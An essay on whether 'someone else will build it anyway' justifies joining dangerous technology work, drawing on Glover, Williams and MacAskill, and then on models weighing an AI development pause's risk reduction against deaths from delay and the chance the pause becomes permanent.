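If the one-country argument is correct, some country will build a dangerous technology whatever the others do. People then conclude that a ban is pointless, that they may take part themselves, or even that they have a duty to take part because somebody worse would otherwise lead. Each conclusion needs its own support. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the British prime minister Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that if Britain stopped making weapons, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". If that is true, closing British factories would not reduce the number of weapons in the world. It doesn't follow that Britain may sell arms to anyone who asks, and still less that it has a duty to.

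### One scientist's choice

In the 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. A hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use the same excuse, so most people suspect that something is wrong with it. It is hard to say what, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

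A related excuse is that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, an engineer on a team of a thousand does a share of any harm the team does. But the story doesn't refute an engineer's claim that a replacement would have done the same work.

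Glover also considers the other effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, and refusing on principle may make colleagues think less of weapons work. Someone who takes the job and secretly works as slowly as possible has to keep lying, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Glover admits that these effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by accepting.

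In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who faces almost exactly this choice. George is in poor health, has small children, and opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches it. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce overall, should tell George to accept. Williams thinks this is wrong. He argues that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that it attacks George's integrity to demand that he give up his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more good.

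Glover replies that when people refuse to do wrong themselves, others may suffer as a result. Williams himself accepts that refusing can do too much harm. In his other example, a captain offers to free nineteen prisoners if a traveller called Jim shoots the twentieth, and will otherwise have all twenty killed. Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot. Someone who joins an AI company to prevent a catastrophe may believe they are in Jim's position, since so many lives are at stake. Unlike Jim, though, they can only guess what will happen if they refuse.

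### How replaceable is anyone?

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) develops the excuse into a theory of career choice. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week, but a replacement would have saved nine. The worker's contribution is then one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if the next candidate would have caused the same emissions, and can give part of the salary away. One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

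People use MacAskill's argument to support more than he claims. He argues that a controversial career can be ethically better than a harmless one, but he says he is not discussing obligations, so his argument doesn't establish a duty to take part. He also does not defend "reprehensible" jobs such as guarding a concentration camp.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, later retreated from the idea. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), it apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version, including as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The next candidate is probably worse at the work, and will do something else if they don't get the job.

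Suppose a researcher would bring a dangerous AI system forward by ten weeks. If they refuse, there is an 80 per cent chance that the company hires someone else, who would bring it forward by nine weeks. On average, refusing delays the system by 10 − 0.8 × 9 = 2.8 weeks. If the replacement were a zealot who would bring it forward by 15 weeks, refusing would instead bring the system forward by two weeks on average, as in George's case. So whether the excuse holds depends on facts about the other candidates that an applicant rarely knows. It is also weakest for the most talented people, because the company would lose most by having to replace them.

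Sometimes the excuse that "someone else will build it anyway" is true only because everyone relies on it. If 100 qualified scientists would each accept a job because they expect another to take it, their expectation is correct, but it would be false if they all refused. Glover considers answering the excuse by asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, but he rejects this question as a guide to action. A state that disarmed on this reasoning while its rivals kept their weapons might be destroyed. This is a good objection to refusing alone, but a scientist could still ask the other 99 whether they would refuse too.

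Refusals can also build on each other. Glover calls this a spiral, and compares it to the way votes for a small party persuade more people that it can win. Nobody can tell in advance how many refusals it takes to start one. Williams doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, because George is not a public figure. The head of an AI company or a government is a public figure, so their refusal would be more likely to influence others.

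### From a job to a race

There is only one job in George's case, so he keeps the zealot out by taking it. A new AI company usually adds a competitor without removing one, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. A company that claims a duty to take part therefore has to show that it displaces other developers and that it is safer than they are. It can displace them to some extent by taking scarce chips and skilled researchers. Outsiders need to be able to check whether it is safer, since every developer is likely to think well of itself.

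Governments can't refuse as freely as George, because they are responsible for protecting their citizens. But protecting them doesn't always require building the same technology as a rival. The United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union was secretly making them, but it could still work on vaccines and detectors. The case for building a technology is much stronger when nothing else can protect a country from a rival that has it.

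### What can people do with a delay?

A ban that will eventually fail can still be useful if people use the delay to prepare. This is the idea behind differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can help even if both kinds are eventually built, because the protective ones may come first. A vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus escapes will save many people who would have died if it had come five years later.

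It is harder to apply when the same research serves both purposes. Methods that make AI models follow instructions help with safety, but they also make the models more useful and attract more investment.

The time is also worth little if safety research is slow. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that must keep the monthly danger below a limit without falling more than a year behind its original schedule. In the main scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its compute to safety, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

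Where a plan does work, it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The company first puts all its compute into safety, then follows its original development path. By then it has more chips, so development needs a smaller share of them and the rest can stay on safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. But these figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

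### When is ten years' delay worth its cost?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for hurrying. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and could expect 1,400 with the cures, launching at once gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching, unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years, and usually less than ten.

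A similar calculation gives an estimate of the value of a ten-year delay. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die in that time, or 7.5 per cent of the 8.3 billion now alive. Suppose that AI would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If the risk of it going badly is R now and S after ten years, a typical person's chance of survival is 1 − R if developers go ahead now and 0.925 × (1 − S) if they wait.

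| Risk now | Waiting is better if the risk falls below | Cut in the risk needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | – |
| 10% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 20% | 13.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 46% | 1% |

For anyone who puts the present risk at 10 per cent or more, whether to wait depends on how quickly safety work reduces that risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, it is 7 per cent after ten years, and waiting is clearly better. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, it is still 18 per cent, and waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents. If one country ignores a ban, the risk may fall this slowly even if safety research goes well, because that country may not use the research.

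The assumption that AI would prevent nearly all deaths strengthens the case for going ahead. If AI prevented only a fifth of them, far fewer people would die because of a delay. With a 20 per cent risk now, the delay would then be justified if it reduced the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, rather than 6.5.

The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as Bostrom's does. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises this omission in *Full speed ahead!*, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a serious objection to any single country going ahead, since it would be risking everyone's lives. But people who are already dying might reasonably answer that nobody asked them to consent to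 a delay.

National leaders may also accept more risk than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, raised a different worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), that a pause could last indefinitely. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA did, but others last. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. He argued that if companies had to prove an AI system was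 safe before the pause could end, they might not manage it for decades. Governments might also be afraid to lift the pause, because developers could suddenly use all the chips built in the meantime.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters in the calculation above. If a ten-year delay halves a 20 per cent risk, it raises the chance of surviving to benefit from AI from 80 to about 83 per cent. A 4 per cent chance that the pause never ends would cancel that gain. But the calculation counts people who never get the cures as if AI had killed them, when they would live ordinary lives and have children. Anyone who gives weight to those lives can accept a larger chance of a permanent pause.

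Barnett also shared Bostrom's worry about surveillance, and thought that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. If so, the pause would end before it led to tyranny, and might still have gained some useful years. The reply is less reassuring about countries that are already autocracies, where the government could use the ban to justify more surveillance and keep the surveillance after the ban ended.

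The fear of a permanent pause is also hard to reconcile with the one-country argument. If a holdout will always break a ban, there is little reason to fear that the ban will last for ever, so anyone who fears this must think that governments might be able to stop the technology. Governments could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by making the ban lapse unless its members vote to renew it, though the German case shows that a short time limit does not guarantee that a ban will end.
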